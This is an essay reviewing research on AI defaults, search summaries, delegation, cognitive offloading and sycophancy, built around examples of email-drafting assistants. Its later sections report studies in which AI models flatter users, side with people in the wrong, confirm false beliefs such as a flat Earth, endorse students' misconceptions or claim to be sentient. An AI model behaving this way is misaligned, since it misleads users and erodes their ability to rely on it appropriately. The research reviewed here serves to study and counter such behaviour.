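Showing an AI-written draft by default encourages people to use it in three ways. The first is ease, since keeping the draft takes no effort and turning the feature off means going into the settings. The second is endorsement, because people tend to read a default as advice from whoever set it. This effect is weaker when they distrust that party, for instance if they suspect the software company of wanting to inflate its usage figures. The third is the reference point. If a draft is already there, an empty box looks like a loss, and that usually weighs more than the gain a draft would offer someone used to an empty box.

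Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared opting out with opting in. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effects varied widely, with 46 of the 58 clearly positive, ten indistinguishable from zero and two clearly negative. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices, a category that would include most software settings.

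To find out why the effects varied, two raters judged how strongly each study's design had engaged each route. Effects were larger in studies that engaged endorsement or the reference point more strongly, but not in those that engaged ease more strongly. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against relying on the surprising result for ease, because the studies hardly varied how difficult it was to opt out. Governments do vary this difficulty, as when Chile, which once let people decline organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, later required a notarised statement. A broader meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, compared six kinds of intervention and found the largest average effect, 0.52, for those that changed effort.

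*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found, in four experiments and a pooled analysis, that defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people's susceptibility to this kind of influence also depends on whether they already wanted the option. The manager should therefore be very susceptible, since he is in a hurry and would have liked a draft anyway, and the learner should be less so.

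### How far to trust the averages

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves every option open. Mertens and colleagues (2022) averaged 447 effects of nudges and got 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Journals are more likely to publish studies in which a nudge worked, so the reanalysis used statistical models that estimate which results are missing and correct the average for them.

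| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise estimate per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure (includes defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of the reanalysis is easy to misread. The corrected data were about equally likely with or without an average effect, both for nudges as a whole and for structural nudges, so they leave the matter undecided. With only the most precise estimates, the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one in both cases. For interventions that only supply information, the evidence was 34 to one against an average effect, or about 11 to one with the most precise estimates. This difference matters to a designer choosing between adding a line of advice and changing a default.

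An average near zero can also hide many real effects. The blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different interventions, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, the reply from Maier's side, accepted that the variation is important. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) adds that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically, with roughly one nudge that backfired, and probably went unpublished, for every nudge that worked. Most nudges could instead have tiny positive effects while a few have large ones, and the published data can't distinguish between these possibilities. Even in the model that Maier's team used, the nudges with a positive true effect average 0.26.

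The evidence seems reliable on the direction of defaults' effect, but not on its size. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies and found that adding them would raise their average to 0.80, but they advise caution because such checks can mislead when results vary this much. The 27-point figure is also hard to apply to an AI assistant because the standard examples, organ donation and pensions, are choices that people make once and seldom revisit. With a draft in the reply box, users choose again with every message and see each time whether the draft was any good.

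### AI answers above search results

Search engines provide much better evidence on AI specifically. Google puts an "AI Overview", a summary written by a language model, above the results of many searches without the user requesting it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) drew on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one, though leaving the browser for five seconds counted as ending the session.

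These pages came from different kinds of searches. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but for only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop wants a link, and someone who asks how high a mountain is may only want the number. Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They found that the differences persisted after they controlled for the length and form of the query and for differences between people, but they decline to call the relationship causal.

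*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) has since settled that point with an experiment. Participants used a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, it hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for those who didn't. The share of these searches with no outside click was 72% with the Overview and 54% without it. The groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger one.

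The effect seems to have depended on the summary's position. Hiding a summary at the top raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made almost no difference (0.68 against 0.69). Google doesn't place summaries at random, so the searches in the two groups may also have involved different kinds of question. In an article for ProMarket, the researchers give a slightly larger estimate of the overall loss of clicks, 39.8%.

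Clicks alone can't show whether this is overreliance. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) counts some searches without a click as successes, because the person found the answer on the page, and describes a test in which clicks improved while the estimated number of these successes fell. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding the summaries didn't change people's satisfaction, and over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure, so by their own account the summaries neither helped nor harmed them much.

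People often fail to notice when a ready-made answer is wrong. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked participants a medical question, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag, and let them search. With ordinary results, 65.9% answered correctly. When the results included an AI summary deliberately generated to give the wrong answer, only 43.2% answered correctly, yet they were about as confident as the first group. The share who opened at least one result fell from 85.2% to 64.2%. The experiment can't show whether summaries do harm on balance, since real ones aren't always wrong, but it shows that many people rely on the summary at the top of the page to answer a medical question.

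But an answer at the top of the page does not always end the search. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, report an experiment with 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post*, some of whom saw an AI answer with up to five cited articles above the usual results. The share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, but clicks on cited articles rose by 14 points and follow-up searches by 11. About 21% of searches ended the session in both groups, and readers with the AI answers opened 6% more articles. Google users also saw the AI answer first, but what people did next probably depended on why they were searching. Perhaps people who search a newspaper's site want to read, while many Google users just want to settle a point.

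### Automatic help and help on request

The studies by Agarwal and Sen and by Lee and colleagues both compared an automatic answer with no answer. Designers also need a comparison with the same answer behind a button. If nine in ten people would have pressed the button, showing the answer automatically saves them a click, but if only one in ten would have, the designer has made the decision for the other nine.

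Unrequested help also has to come at the right time. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) tested a system that estimated when participants needed help from a language model and offered it unasked. The best of three versions matched participants' own reports only 61% of the time. Models that offer more help in the middle of a conversation face the same difficulty. A button lets the user decide when she is stuck, although she may press it before she has really tried.

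### When both routes are open

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, studied how people behave when they can do a task themselves or hand it to an assistant. They had 73 undergraduates manage posts, user accounts and permissions in a web application built for the study. Each of the 16 tasks involved creating, reading, updating or deleting records. One group had only the graphical interface. The hybrid group also had a chat assistant that could do the tasks, but got no advice on when to use it. The AI-first group had both and was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

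| Average per task | Graphical only | Hybrid | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 9.99 | 8.05 | 5.71 |
| Page changes | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.56 |
| Seconds | 48.2 | 51.9 | 46.6 |

Clicks fell by 43% from the first group to the last, but the differences in time were small enough to be due to chance. The time included phrasing requests, waiting for the assistant and checking its work. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in speed.

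Dizon and colleagues expected people to do the riskier operations themselves, but found no sign of this. Participants sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting records, the same as when reading them, and 0.25 when updating them. They conclude that designers can't count on users to hold back, and should build previews, confirmations and an undo function into operations done through the assistant, which becomes pressing with agents. The advice is sensible, but the finding only weakly supports it. Participants were deleting records in a system built for an experiment, because the task told them to, and had nothing to lose. Message counts also don't show whether a request was careful or careless.

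Differences between people accounted for about half the variation in the number of messages. Even in the AI-first group, some people used the assistant for many tasks and others hardly used it. Dizon and colleagues suspect that a stable tendency to trust machines explains these differences, but they did not measure it. Habit or typing speed might also explain them.

### Would a default do more than an instruction?

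Dizon and colleagues therefore recommend against making delegation the default. Telling people to use the assistant was the strongest push in their study, but it raised average use only modestly. They argue that if an explicit instruction doesn't produce uniform use, a default won't either.

The conclusion is true but doesn't establish much. Hardly any default produces uniform behaviour, and many people still choose otherwise after an average shift of 27 points. A shift of that size would still please a company that wanted more delegation, and it should worry anyone concerned about overreliance.

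The inference also assumes that instructions and defaults work in the same way, which is only partly true. An instruction endorses an option more strongly than any default does, but it doesn't change the effort required or the reference point. Participants in the AI-first group still had to remember the assistant, turn to the chat box and phrase a request, up to 16 times, with the familiar pages and forms in front of them throughout. If that experiment had a default, it was the graphical interface, and participants still used it fairly often despite an explicit instruction to do otherwise.

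The analysis of default studies somewhat supports the inference, since endorsement mattered and ease did not appear to. But the reference point mattered too, and the studies barely tested ease. The search experiment is stronger evidence against the inference. Nobody told Agarwal and Sen's participants to read the summaries, and hardly anyone noticed when they disappeared, yet clicks changed by more than a third. Endorsement can't easily explain this, because a summary halfway down the page also had Google's endorsement but no measurable effect.

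A default can push users only so far. In Agarwal and Sen's study, a third group had an extension that redirected every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. This redirection is close to a demand in Davis's terms. Many more people dropped out of this group, and many participants installed other extensions to get round the redirection. Those who stayed clicked on far fewer websites, but they were in effect a self-selected group.

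A default's effect probably depends on what it supplies. A chat panel that opens with the program still leaves the user to think of a request, so its effect may be about as modest as that of an instruction. A finished draft in the reply box requires nothing from the user, so its effect can't be estimated from that of an instruction. An experiment could test this by giving some people the instruction, some the finished draft, some both and some neither, on tasks where the assistant is sometimes wrong.

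People differ widely, which is a reason to let each user choose the default. The email program could ask once, at the start, whether the user wants it to draft replies, comment on her own drafts or stay out of the way. The manager would choose drafted replies, and the learner would choose comments. A single setting would still fit badly on some days, such as when the learner gets a letter from the tax office and doesn't want to practise on it.

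## The effort of asking, doing and checking

The learner can answer a letter from the tax office by writing the reply herself, sending the assistant's draft unchecked, or checking the draft before she sends it. Her best choice depends on how much a correct reply matters, how likely each method is to produce one, and how much work each takes.

### Three payoffs

Let V be the value of a right result over a wrong one, measured in minutes of the user's time. If V is 60, she would give up an hour to have the reply right rather than wrong. A mistake that does damage therefore raises V. Let p be the chance of a right result if she accepts the assistant's answer, q the chance if she works alone, and r the chance if she checks the answer. The payoffs are:

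- accept: pV − cost of asking
- do: qV − cost of doing
- check: rV − cost of asking − cost of checking

Suppose p is 0.90, q is 0.95 and r is 0.98, and that asking takes 1 minute, checking 10 and doing 30.

| | V = 60 | V = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 54 − 1 = 53 | 270 − 1 = 269 |
| Do | 57 − 30 = 27 | 285 − 30 = 255 |
| Check | 58.8 − 11 = 47.8 | 294 − 11 = 283 |

She should therefore send the everyday message without checking the draft, but check the letter to the tax office. Checking raises the chance of a right result by 0.08, so it is worthwhile when 0.08V exceeds the 10 minutes it takes, which means when V is above 125 minutes.

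If checking took only 2 minutes, the threshold would fall to 25 and she should check both. A sensible, busy person checks more when checking takes little time, for instance when the program shows each date and sum in the draft next to the line of the original letter it came from.

A quick check will usually miss more errors than a thorough one. Suppose the 2-minute check catches only half of what the 10-minute check does, so that r is 0.94. The quick check is still better than accepting the answer unchecked when V is above 50, and the thorough check is worth the extra time only when V is above 200. A program could reasonably offer both. Checks also have to take less time as assistants improve to stay worthwhile, since there are fewer errors left to catch.

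Unless the learner values practice for its own sake, doing the task herself is never the best option in this example, because checking a draft takes 19 fewer minutes and is more likely to give a right result. She should write the everyday message herself if the practice is worth more than 26 minutes to her, and the tax letter if it is worth more than 28. Doing a task herself is also best when it is so short that asking would take longer.

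### Overreliance as a response to cost

In the early 2020s, many researchers attributed overreliance to flaws in human thinking, such as anchoring on the first answer people see. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they could gain, and go along with the AI when the effort isn't worth it.

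In most of the five experiments, which involved 731 people in total, participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Overreliance was the share of its wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 mazes, which are easy to solve by eye. Drawing the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes, where following a line takes much less effort than finding the way. Participants given written directions ("left, up, right"), which take longer to follow, accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the line. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted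 a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

In the fourth experiment, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was 50 cents. At the usual pay in these experiments, $4 for 20 minutes, 50 cents is the pay for two and a half minutes of work and 1 cent is the pay for three seconds. Because the AI was right most of the time, even a perfect check added, on average, only about half a minute's pay at the higher reward and less than a second's pay at the lower. The first three experiments paid nothing extra for a right answer, so participants who checked presumably did so because they like getting mazes right.

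Mazes suit the theory unusually well because anyone who looks can see that a line through a wall is wrong. But the learner may not recognise a rude phrase however long she looks at it, so for her r is barely higher than p.

Checking real work also takes much longer. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an earlier study in which programmers spent 22.4% of their session time thinking about and verifying suggestions from Copilot, a coding assistant. They kept checking suggestions even after accepting them. People can save time by checking in stages. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes 22 professional analysts who first checked what the AI had done and then, if something looked off, whether the results made sense. However, an error that looks fine at the first stage may be missed.

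### Too many reminders

Using an assistant to draft a letter is a form of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. Shopping lists and phone alarms are older forms. Psychologists can test whether people offload too much by setting fixed rewards for doing a task with and without the aid.

In *Optimal Use of Reminders*, Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020) gave people a memory task in which they could earn the full reward for each item they remembered unaided, or a smaller reward for each item they remembered with reminders. A later review by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, works through the arithmetic of this choice. If each item remembered unaided is worth 10 points, someone who remembers 55% of items unaided and all of them with reminders will earn an average of 5.5 points per item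 from memory alone. She should therefore use reminders if items remembered with them are worth 6 points each, but not if they are worth 5.

Participants used reminders too often, even when they could earn more money by choosing well. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) measured this bias with an updated version of the task. Given how well untrained participants actually remembered, they should have switched to reminders when using them earned about 6.7 points, but they switched at about 5.1.

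People overuse reminders partly because they underrate their memory. In the 2020 experiments, underconfidence predicted excessive use of reminders, and advice about which option was likely to earn more removed the bias toward reminders. Ngai and Gilbert had some participants predict their score before each of five practice rounds and then see how they had done. These participants' bias was about half that of the untrained group. Predicting without seeing the result didn't help.

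Another cause is that remembering is tiring. In one of the 2020 experiments, easy practice and praise made a group overconfident, yet they still used too many reminders. The review also describes work by Sachdeva and Gilbert in which paying people for performance reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Payment may persuade someone who is avoiding effort to make it, but it gives no reason to change to someone who is merely wrong about her memory, because she already believes she is choosing the better option.

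Whether this is a mistake depends on what one counts besides points. A person who finds remembering unpleasant might reasonably give up a point or two to avoid it. Offloading too little can also hurt performance, since participants forgot about 45% of the items without reminders and about 5% with them.

Simulations in *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* suggest that the effort of setting a reminder matters most when a task is moderately difficult. If the same is true of AI assistants, moving a button one click closer will have the most effect on tasks the user could do herself with moderate effort, probably including most of the learner's letters.

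### The time it takes to ask

People also misjudge how long it takes to get help from AI assistants. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people on small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. When people were free to choose, they used a chatbot for 47% of the tasks. A separate group, asked only how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI for 33%.

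Other groups predicted how long the tasks would take or actually did them, with or without the chatbot.

| Average seconds per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With the chatbot | 43.3 | 86.2 |

People expected the chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved them 7.5, a saving small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, it made them 10 seconds slower. Writing the request took 48.7 seconds on average, even though 41% of the requests were copies of the instructions. People knew how fast they were without the chatbot, but they seem to have forgotten that writing requests and reading answers take time.

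The chatbot did make the tasks feel easier, with an average effort rating of 1.74 on a seven-point scale, against 2.36 for people working alone. That is a benefit for anyone who would rather spend a minute copying and reading than a minute thinking, though Yu and colleagues found that people overestimated it too. Experience may not correct the error about time. In a companion paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that frequent AI users were no better at predicting how much time it would save.

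These participants had to type or paste a request into a chat box. A "Draft reply" button reduces this to a single click, so the manager is nearly right to believe that asking takes no effort. He can still underestimate how long it takes to read the draft properly.

### Beliefs about the assistant and oneself

Users also have to guess p, the chance that the assistant will be right, and q, the chance that they will be right themselves. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how these guesses affect delegation. Their 240 participants did ten rounds each of spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60%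 of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds.

Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability. Holding the other rating constant, the odds of delegating were about 47% higher when the AI's rating was 20 points higher, and about 27% lower when self-confidence was 20 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI are the main driver, but the difference between the two effects is small compared with the uncertainty in each, so it seems safer to say that both matter.

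After each round, participants moved their rating of the AI in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs from evidence. They also carried impressions from one task to the next, so someone who finished a task 10 points more optimistic about the AI started the next about 3 points more optimistic.

Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. An assistant's success at one task is some evidence that it will do well at another, but that evidence can be very weak. A manager who has seen the assistant write a graceful apology has learned little about whether it will quote the right price. He also seldom sees the correct answer, as the participants did in every round, so his beliefs probably improve more slowly than theirs.

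### Questions without a right answer

The formula doesn't help much with questions like whether to leave a job, because nobody can say what p would be. People can still use an assistant for such questions more than they themselves would like.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat histories of 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. A language model classified the 140,834 messages, separating personal requests for the AI to supply a judgement, a decision or wording from personal requests for help working these out. The paper calls the first kind oracle use. For example, "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" is oracle use, but asking how different people might see the boundary is not. Oracle use rose steadily between December 2022 and August 2026.

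Before seeing the results, participants ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 identified their most frequent use. As a group, they ranked having the AI make decisions fourth, though it was the most common use, and having it lay out the considerations second, though it was second to last.

After seeing the results, 35 participants expressed surprise. Overall, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 said they used it less than they would like. Nineteen said they intended to use it less as an oracle. One participant wrote that they tend to let the AI decide when they are under stress, and go back to working things out alone when life is normal again.

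This is good evidence that people don't know how they use these systems, and weaker evidence that they overuse them. The researchers described the two kinds of use to participants as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Few people would like to see themselves in the first description, which may explain some of the wrong guesses and some of the regret. The oracle category is also broad enough to include asking for a text message saying you can't make it, so the manager would score high just for clearing his inbox. A request also doesn't show what the person did with the answer, and the study did not check whether the 19 changed their behaviour.

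A separate experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that people ask machines for things they would hesitate to ask a person for. In it, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a chat partner. Those who knew the partner was an AI made oracle requests in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those told it was another participant. The supposed human was also a language model, and its different style of reply may explain some of the gap. But asking an AI what to do is also less embarrassing, and the formula should probably count embarrassment as part of the effort of asking.

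### Habit or choice

One of the 52 participants resolved to think before asking, because "Right now I just type what comes to my head." That sounds like habit, as do the accounts in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), in which young adults who depended on chatbots described using them often and in many contexts, whether or not this was appropriate. But a person might also use a chatbot for everything because she has concluded, rightly or wrongly, that it is good at everything.

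Experiments on repetition leave the same doubt. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, and then let them choose. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Gilbert and colleagues' review reports a similar result from Scarampi and Gilbert, in which people tended to keep using whichever method they had first been required to use, reminders or memory. But after using AI, Yu's participants were also more convinced that it was faster, so they may have chosen it deliberately, on the basis of a false belief.

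A manager who clicks to delegate routine mail without thinking isn't necessarily acting out of habit. Deciding whether to delegate takes effort, and the manager may have decided once that routine mail isn't worth deciding about each time. A sensible rule like this looks the same as a habit until circumstances change, so a researcher has to change them to tell the two apart. If habit is a learned response to a familiar cue, the possible causes of overuse predict different results from such a change.

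| Change | If the cause is a mistaken belief | If it is dislike of effort | If it is habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the user the true times and error rates | Use falls | Little change | Little change |
| Pay more for right answers | Little change | Use falls | Little change at first |
| Move and rename the button without adding work | Little change | Little change | Use falls, at least for a while |

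In the reminder studies, each of the first two changes reduced overuse, so mistaken beliefs and dislike of effort both seem to play a part there. An email company could easily make the third. It could move the manager's "Draft reply" button for a few weeks chosen at random, and in other weeks tell him truthfully that drafts to one client usually need rewriting. If he stops asking for drafts to that client, he is still weighing whether a draft is worth the effort, and better information will help him. If he keeps clicking until the button moves, more information about the assistant's accuracy probably won't make much difference.

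## Agreement, warmth and offers to do more

Moving the "Draft reply" button may interrupt a habit, but it doesn't change how the assistant talks after the click. Suppose two assistants open from the same button and write equally good English. One praises a learner's letter and offers to polish the rest, while the other points out a wrong verb and stops. Both take the same number of steps to use, so any difference in how often she returns comes from what Lewin calls valence, or how much each assistant attracts her.

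Four conversational behaviours could make delegating to an assistant more appealing: agreeing with the user, sounding warm or human, giving a finished product when the user asked for a hint, and ending with an offer to do the next step. Researchers have run good experiments on agreement and some on warmth, but hardly any on the other two.

### Agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of giving accurate answers or useful criticism. Users rarely recognise it, because being agreed with or flattered feels much like being right.

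Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, using only posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o, as The Decoder reports, called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that there were no bins.

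Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn chat. On seven-point scales, those who chatted with the agreeing assistant rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disagreeing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing ones.

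People also rated the agreeing assistant's replies as better, and their ratings of how likely they were to use it again were 13% higher. This is the clearest evidence that agreement makes asking more appealing, but the comparison was with an assistant that disapproved, so some of the 13% may reflect a dislike of criticism. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Cheng and colleagues also measured only whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

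In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one, which was indistinguishable from no improvement. They relied on both to a similar degree, but more often followed bad advice from the agreeing one. They rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

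The gap between the two chatbots is probably wider than it would be in ordinary use, because a separate model had the list of faults and passed the student's misconceptions to both, which left the correcting chatbot better informed than most assistants would be. The study is also small, but it suggests that agreement can make people's reliance less appropriate without making them rely more, so a company that tracked only usage or satisfaction would miss the problem.

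Bo and colleagues found in pilot sessions that the two chatbots behaved alike when students only asked what was wrong with the code, because the students had given them no opinion to agree with. They therefore had participants write down their own hypotheses first. Forming a view before asking is good practice for learners, but they may do better not to share it with the assistant.

### An assistant that disagrees

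If agreement attracts people, honest disagreement should put some of them off. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with four personas of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline persona had no added instructions. They instructed the objective persona to put accuracy ahead of agreement and stay respectful, the mildly sycophantic persona to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the strongly sycophantic persona never to say that the user was wrong.

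Naveed and Fain measured accuracy under pressure by having a simulated user repeatedly challenge the model's answers and argue for wrong ones. They then recruited 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and another 198 to write two emails and revise them with the AI's feedback. Each person interacted with only one persona.

| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
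|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test without pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Discussions after which opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Gain in email score (scale of 0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Words added to the email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

In the discussions, people rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic persona, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline. People also trusted it less than the baseline. Neither sycophantic persona scored reliably higher than the baseline on any of these measures, perhaps because the baseline was already quite sycophantic.

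The personas did not differ reliably in how often people changed their opinions. Confidence fell after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the baseline, but the difference became borderline significant once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Slightly lower confidence is not obviously harmful on a question as open as the four-day week.

The personas did not differ reliably in the quality of the final emails either. The estimates make a difference of more than about 0.2 points from the baseline unlikely, compared with an average gain of 0.3 points from revising. People who worked with the objective persona added more words than those who worked with the mildly sycophantic one, but their emails were no better. A more agreeable persona did not keep people talking longer in either study, although both tasks were short and paid, which left little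 room for such an effect.

The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so no participant in these studies chose a pleasant wrong answer over an unpleasant right one. The objective persona was told to skip unnecessary praise, point out flaws unasked, admit uncertainty and stop once it had made its point, and any of these instructions could have made people like it less. Naveed and Fain say they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it.

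### Warmth

When an assistant sounds warm, the user feels that it is on her side. This may encourage her to ask again, and perhaps to check its answers less. The effect is difficult for researchers to study because warmth usually comes with agreement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models on several thousand chatbot replies that they had rewritten in a warmer style without changing the facts. The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. In one illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model responds with sympathy and confirms that the Earth is flat.

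Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style left their accuracy about the same or better, so the warm style probably caused the loss of accuracy. The models trained to be warm still scored almost as well as before on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had weaker and less consistent effects.

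But the training for warmth included "validating language" alongside empathy and informality, so the models may have learned to agree partly because the training examples were agreeable. The study also used models from 2024 and involved no users. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies, would avoid the problem. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) begins to test a similar idea by pairing disagreeable users with warm, calming replies in the training data, but it addresses harmful requests rather than factual mistakes.

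One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments separated tone from content. Its 804 participants read a reply that agreed or disagreed with them, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement had all the effects described above. Style had no reliable effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how much they wanted to return to the assistant. This suggests that most of the harm comes from what the assistant says, and that making it sound colder would do little good. However, participants read only one reply, about an imaginary conflict, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of a warm assistant that someone uses every day for a year.

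*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied a chatbot's praise and agreement separately in live chats with 224 people about driverless cars. When the chatbot was full of praise, people rated it less authentic if it adopted their opinion (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than if it kept presenting both sides (4.03). When its tone was neutral, they rated it more authentic if it adopted their opinion (4.09 against 3.71). The result is fragile because participants barely noticed the difference in tone, but it suggests that a company that removes the praise and keeps the agreement could remove the one sign that would have put users on their guard.

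People can resist a chatbot's agreement when they see that it is false. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people used a chatbot that either behaved normally or endorsed obvious factual errors. Those whose chatbot endorsed errors trusted it only 58% of the time, and their trust fell as they kept using it. The students with the faulty programs could not tell that the agreement was false because they shared the misconceptions.

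The evidence on long use is only correlational. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was on average more than 50% longer than after other messages. Such messages may hold people's attention, or people who are already absorbed may prompt the chatbot to produce them.

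### When warmth helps

A cold assistant has drawbacks too. If the learner is ashamed of her mistakes, she may not show her letters to anyone, and she will stop using an assistant that makes her feel stupid. Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026) criticize chatbots' friendly manner in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, but they report that people ask ChatGPT many questions they wouldn't dare to ask anyone else. Warmth could correct underreliance in someone who avoids useful help.

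Whether that justifies a less accurate assistant depends on how many more people it attracts. Suppose people answer a question correctly 50% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a neutral assistant, a gain of 30 percentage points. A warmer assistant that is 7 points less accurate gives a gain of 23, so it does more good overall if it attracts just over 13 users for every 10 who would have used the neutral one. For sad users, the loss is 12 points, and it would need about 17. Increases of that size are conceivable, but none of these experiments recruited people who avoid asking for help, so nobody knows whether warmth would attract enough of them. The extra errors would also fall disproportionately on users who already believe something false and most need correcting.

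An assistant may not have to give up warmth to encourage appropriate reliance. It can be as warm about the user's work as about its own. Telling a language learner "You nearly had it, try the verb again" is friendly, and it makes writing, rather than delegating, more attractive to the learner.

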